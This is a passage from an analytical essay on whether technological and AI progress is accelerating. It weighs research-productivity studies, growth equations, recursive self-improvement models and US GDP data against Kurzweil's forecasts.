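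The best argument for a slowdown concerns reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that uses problems with checkable answers. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* estimates that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year afterwards, and predicts a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Reinforcement learning at first used a tiny share of training computing, so companies could increase it much faster than their total computing. If that share rises from 1 to 50 percent in two years while the total grows fourfold a year, computing for reinforcement learning grows 800-fold. After that, it can't grow much faster than the total. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI and computing, also expects an appreciable slowdown from 2027.

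Unlike most S-curve forecasts, this argument includes a cause and a date for the predicted slowdown. METR's November results show no slowdown on checkable tasks yet, though 2027 will be a better test.

The evidence for a speed-up comes mainly from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses data on models the company had not released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the main figures. Anthropic's own capabilities index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR estimates that overall progress on well-defined tasks has about doubled in speed, and it attributes most of the increase to Anthropic's use of AI in its research.

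If a linear index starts to climb twice as fast, the doubling time of the corresponding time horizon halves. If doubling times kept shrinking, growth would be faster than exponential, as Kurzweil once expected of computing. That would also explain the view of Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as saying that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, will come in 2027 after all.

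One year of data from one company is weak support for such a large conclusion. METR itself cautions that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate the improvement. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, believes the acceleration is real but concedes that the data from released models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos, with no change in the rate of improvement.

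The cause of the acceleration is also in dispute. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it, while the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. Outsiders can't check who is right, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

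## Whether steady growth needs ever more research effort

AI companies got most of their recent growth in computing power by spending more, and economists have found a similar pattern in much older technologies. They measure research productivity, which is a technology's rate of improvement divided by the research effort put into it. If research productivity falls, growth slows unless the number of researchers rises enough to compensate.

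### Chips, crops and medicine

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares research effort with results in several fields. It measures effort as research spending divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. For individual diseases, it uses the number of published papers or clinical trials instead.

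| Field | Measure of output | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | Percentage growth in transistors per chip | 18-fold |
| Crops, 1969–2009 | Percentage growth in yield per acre | About 5 percent a year on average |
| Cancer and heart disease, from 1975 | Years of life saved | 1.2-fold to 25-fold |
| US economy, 1930s–2000s | Growth in total factor productivity | 41-fold |

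Total factor productivity is the amount an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. The chip figure is the simplest to interpret. Transistor counts grew by about 35 percent a year throughout, but this growth took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues argue in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the result depends on what counts as an idea. Research productivity fell 18-fold if each idea raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage, but it rose 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, because chips were gaining over a million times as many transistors a year in 2014 as in 1971. They also criticize Bloom and colleagues for changing the unit between fields, using percentage growth for chips and crops but years of life for medicine.

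Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* similarly asks why exponential growth should be the benchmark. It is the right benchmark for Kurzweil's claims because he forecasts exponential growth. The chip study tests that forecast regardless of what it shows about ideas in general. Bloom and colleagues granted that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" would be a more accurate title.

Another of Guzey's objections helps Kurzweil more. A single technology may run into diminishing returns while new ones keep appearing. Kurzweil makes the same argument about paradigms, and the chip study covers only one paradigm. Bloom and colleagues accepted this possibility, so they looked at the whole US economy, where research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s but productivity was growing no faster. Guzey and colleagues reply that total factor productivity is a terrible measure of innovation. Statisticians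 calculate it as the growth left over after accounting for labour and capital, so it also includes their measurement errors. This objection weakens the 41-fold figure, but Kurzweil still lacks a measure of the whole economy that shows constant research productivity.

### Drugs, inventions and citations

Drug research is a hard case for Kurzweil because its output per dollar fell while its tools improved quickly. In 2012 Jack Scannell and three colleagues counted the new drugs that American regulators approved for each billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. According to Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*, the number had halved about every nine years since 1950. By 2010 it had fallen a hundredfold, during decades when DNA sequencing improved faster than computer chips. Scannell called the trend Eroom's law, from "Moore" spelled backwards.

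The usual criticism, which Science-Based Medicine makes in passing, is that counting drugs ignores their quality. A cure for hepatitis C counts the same as a slightly better antihistamine. Regulators also demand more evidence than they did in 1950, and a new drug has to compete with all the old ones, many of which are now cheap. So some of the extra cost comes from higher standards rather than harder science. The trend also stopped soon after Scannell published it, and approvals per dollar rose during the 2010s. Soft Machines' *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry* had mocked extrapolation by extending the curve to 2329, when a single drug would cost more than the world's output.

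Huebner, the Navy physicist whose paper opened the scientific debate in 2005, used about 7,200 events from a published history of science and technology. He divided the number of events in each decade by world population and found that the rate peaked in 1873. By 2005 it was about seven innovations a year per billion people, roughly the same as in 1600. Kurzweil fairly called the list arbitrary, but his own milestones have the same weakness, and they produced an acceleration instead of a slowdown.

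Huebner's result depends as much on dividing by population as on his choice of events. The world had roughly 0.55 billion people in 1600 and 6.5 billion in 2005, so a yearly rate of seven innovations per billion people means about four innovations in 1600 and 45 in 2005, a roughly twelvefold increase that matches the growth in population. If the count is sound, it is evidence that innovation per person has fallen since 1873, but not that the world's total output of innovations has returned to its 1600 level.

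Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk tried in 2023 to measure how much new work displaces what came before. They examined 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and gave each a score based on later citations:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. A score of 1 means that the works citing the paper cite none of its references, as if it had made them obsolete. The average score for papers fell by 92 to 100 percent between 1945 and 2010, depending on the field.

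Critics soon noticed a flaw in the formula. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are zero, and the paper scores a perfect 1 as soon as anyone cites it. In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues reported that such papers, which are more common in old records, produced most of the decline. Park's team replied that a decline remains after adjusting for them. The team had also found that the number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant. Since the number of papers grew enormously, this again suggests that each breakthrough takes more effort, but not that there are fewer of them.

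### An equation for growth

A simple equation separates the effort from the difficulty. Let A be the level of a technology, S the research effort and g the percentage growth rate of A. Then

g = a × Sʳ × A⁻ᵇ

where a is a constant. The exponent r measures the returns to effort. If r = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth, and if r is smaller, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how fast further improvement gets harder as the technology advances.

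For g to stay constant, Sʳ has to rise exactly as fast as Aᵇ. Effort must therefore grow at the rate

growth of S = b × g / r

Between 1971 and 2014, research effort on chips grew 18-fold, or 6.7 percent a year, while transistor counts grew 35 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives b/r ≈ 0.19, which means that each 1 percent improvement in chips raised the effort needed for the same growth by about 0.2 percent. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues put b at about 3 if r = 1, so a 1 percent improvement raised the effort needed by about 3 percent. Chips improved quickly partly because the difficulty rose slowly relative to the gains.

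Kurzweil's model amounts to b = 0 if effort means spending. But if b had been zero, 18 times the effort should have made transistor counts grow faster, unless the additional researchers achieved nothing. This would be true even if chipmakers hired them because chips had become profitable rather than because they needed more researchers.

If research effort stopped growing, the equation gives a growth rate of g/(1 + bgt) after t years. With r = 1, a transistor count that doubles every two years would take 4.6 years to double two decades later. This is a much gentler slowdown than the complexity brake suggests. Growth would no longer be exponential, but chips would keep improving for a long time.

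### When machines do the research

Everything so far assumes that people do the research. If machines do it, and their research ability rises in proportion to A, then S can be replaced by A, and the equation becomes

g = c × A^(r − b)

with c a new constant. If r is larger than b, growth accelerates without any additional people or money. If b is larger, it fades.

With r = 1, the estimate for chips (b = 0.19) implies that progress will accelerate, while the estimate for the economy (b = 3) implies that it will fade. But the chip result assumes that a machine with twice the transistors is twice as good at research, which few if any people believe. If research ability rises only as Aˢ, progress accelerates only if r × s exceeds b. For chips, each doubling of the transistor count would have to make machines at least 14 percent better at chip research.

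In 2014 Naam gave an example in which growth fades. He assumed that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, and that a team builds an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team. He calculated that this AI could design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself, because the square root of 2 is 1.41, about 70 percent of 2.

This underrates the AI. The team, with an intelligence of 1, solved a problem of difficulty 2² = 4. An AI with an intelligence of 2 should be able to solve one of difficulty 8 in the same time and build a successor with an intelligence of √8, or about 2.8. The next two would reach about 3.4 and 3.7, and later ones would approach 4 but never pass it.

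That limit depends on each AI starting from scratch. If each AI starts from its predecessor's design and only has to overcome the remaining difficulty, intelligence rises by equal amounts in equal times. This is the equation with r = 1 and b = 2, where growth never stops but its percentage rate keeps falling. A company could also run more copies. If the number of copies rose in proportion to their intelligence, total effort would rise with the square of intelligence, and growth would be exponential again for as long as the company could keep buying computers.

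The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more general case in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which argues against the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He disputes David Chalmers's proposal that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers's evidence was that Turing helped create the computer, which an average person would not have done, although Turing's abilities differed fairly little from an average person's. Thorstad replies that Chalmers chose a single moment at the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available.

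Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. Replacing human researchers with machines does not help, he argues, because the fish are just as hard to catch whoever is fishing. In the equation, b depends on the problem, so it stays the same when machines take over. He is right about that, but it doesn't establish his conclusion that even slowly falling research productivity, compounded over many rounds of self-improvement, would slow growth substantially. Gains in effort compound too, and they outweigh the fall in productivity if r × s is larger than b.

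Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is more convincing. If machines speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit and the remaining tenth not at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Such a bottleneck makes r shrink as effort grows, so growth could accelerate for a while and then stall.

Thorstad also challenges his opponents to name any plausible measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially, since most performance scores have risen at best linearly while computing power rose exponentially. METR's time horizon is now such a measure, at least for software tasks. But he could still ask whether a machine with twice the time horizon is twice as good at designing its successor.

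### The feedback loop in 2026

AI companies now use their own models for research, so the question can be put to data. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if human staff, computing power and other outside inputs stopped growing. It occurs in their model if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

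- the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1 percent more research effort, where efficiency means how little computing a given level of ability takes
- the gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the number of index points gained when efficiency rises by a given factor

They set the first at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. They set the last at 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. The product then exceeds 1 if one index point raises research effort by more than about 15 percent (1/6.5).

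Cunningham and colleagues had to rely for the actual figure on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. The benefit had been close to zero in February 2025, and Anthropic's models had since gained 16 points on the index. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold. The true gain per point may be even lower, because Cunningham and colleagues think four is very likely too high and staff productivity is only part of research effort.

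Other uncertainties point the opposite way. The 9 percent is an average, and if the first ten points raised productivity only 1.4-fold, the last six must have added more than 17 percent each. The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. With their other values unchanged, that lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, and the loop would already be self-sustaining. The calculation is useful for identifying what to measure, but it can't yet establish whether the loop is self-sustaining.

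A loop below the threshold can still make progress much faster. At 9 percent per point the product is about 0.56. In the long run, feedback of that strength multiplies the growth that comes from hiring more researchers by 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3. AI could therefore double the pace of progress, but the pace would drop if companies stopped adding people and computers.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a delay to this kind of model. A better AI raises research productivity only after a company has deployed it and used it to improve the next one, so even a strong feedback loop could take time to show up in the data.

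Experiments are the most likely bottleneck. In 2024, about 90 percent of OpenAI's computing for research and development went to experiments and other work outside the final training of its products. If AI researchers propose ten times as many ideas but the company can test only twice as many, much of the gain is lost. Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI to speed up tasks with easily checked results first, so software could improve very quickly while the rest of the economy hardly changed.

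Anthropic's own reports fit a loop that is growing stronger but remains incomplete. The company said in 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. METR's October estimate that progress had about doubled is compatible with this, because it covers a single year and only well-defined tasks. Anthropic's automation index rose much faster, from less than 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. The index measures the share of the company's AI research work that Claude "leads" under human supervision, as rated by the company's own models. Even at face value, 26 percent is a modest share. If Claude did that work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

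Naam thinks the public evidence shows no intelligence explosion. In September 2026 he pointed out that results on OpenAI's real research tasks were flat. OpenAI's later usage figures, in which agents complete a growing share of research tasks alone, weaken that point. But the Epoch index supports his broader view. Engineers at Anthropic merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, while the best score on the index kept rising at about the same rate. Either most of the extra code did little to improve models, or progress had become so much harder that companies needed all of it to maintain that rate.

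### GDP and the missing trillions

If accelerating technology were transforming the economy, gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces for sale, should be growing faster and faster. Modis instead expected percentage growth to keep falling, as the S-curve he fitted to US GDP implies, and so far it has. After inflation, the US economy grew by about 4 percent a year from 1950 to 1973, 3 percent from 1973 to 2000 and 2 percent from 2000 to 2024.

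Those averages don't establish that output has a ceiling, however. A simple S-curve fitted to the three averages levels off at about one and a half times 2024 output, but it puts growth in 2024 at 1.5 percent, when actual growth was 2.8 percent. Much of the long decline in growth also came from a workforce that was growing more slowly, which is unrelated to technology reaching its limits. Modis was right about the decline, but the data don't confirm his explanation.

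Kurzweil's forecast did worse. In his 2001 essay he wrote that the economy could safely grow by more than 3.5 percent a year, and that its underlying growth would follow a double exponential. He also expected recessions to be shallow and short. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), by the American policy group FAI, checked the 3.5 percent claim against growth from 2002 to 2024. Growth exceeded that rate only in 2004, during the housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. The recession that began in late 2007 was the deepest since the 1930s. FAI adds that Kurzweil dropped the key paragraph from later versions of the essay.

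Productivity growth slowed as well. American output per hour rose by about 2.7 percent a year from 2000 to 2007 and by only about 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil acknowledges the slowdown but attributes it to the statistics, which record what people pay and so miss most of the value of cheap or free information products. The computer he used as a student cost $3.1 million in 1963. A smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times more powerful but adds only a few hundred dollars to GDP.

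He supports this with an estimate for social media. American adults who used it spent about two hours a day on it in 2019. At the minimum wage, their time was worth about $1 trillion a year, compared with $36 billion in advertising revenue.

The sum is too small to make the forecast correct. One trillion dollars was just under 5 percent of US GDP in 2019. If all of it had appeared since 2004, when Facebook began, it would raise average annual growth by about 0.3 percentage points, from about 2 percent to 2.3, still well short of 3.5. The method probably overstates the benefit too, because people who gave up social media would do something else they enjoyed, and only the difference in enjoyment is a gain. In 2017 the economist Chad Syverson calculated that the productivity slowdown since 2004 had reduced US output by about $3 trillion a year by 2015, and found that estimates of the hidden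 value of digital products were far smaller.

FAI suggests the simpler explanation that people value each tenfold improvement in computing less than the one before. It also cites research finding that better video games have led some young men to work less. If so, a technology can make people happier while lowering GDP.

Some of Kurzweil's admirers still expect faster progress to show up in the growth statistics. Elon Musk has predicted double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months, according to FAI's January 2026 article. FAI fitted a standard forecasting model to growth since late 2020 and found that even one quarter at an annual rate of 10 percent before the end of 2027 would fall far outside the expected range. A quarter at 5 percent would not, since the US economy has often grown that fast for a few months without AI.
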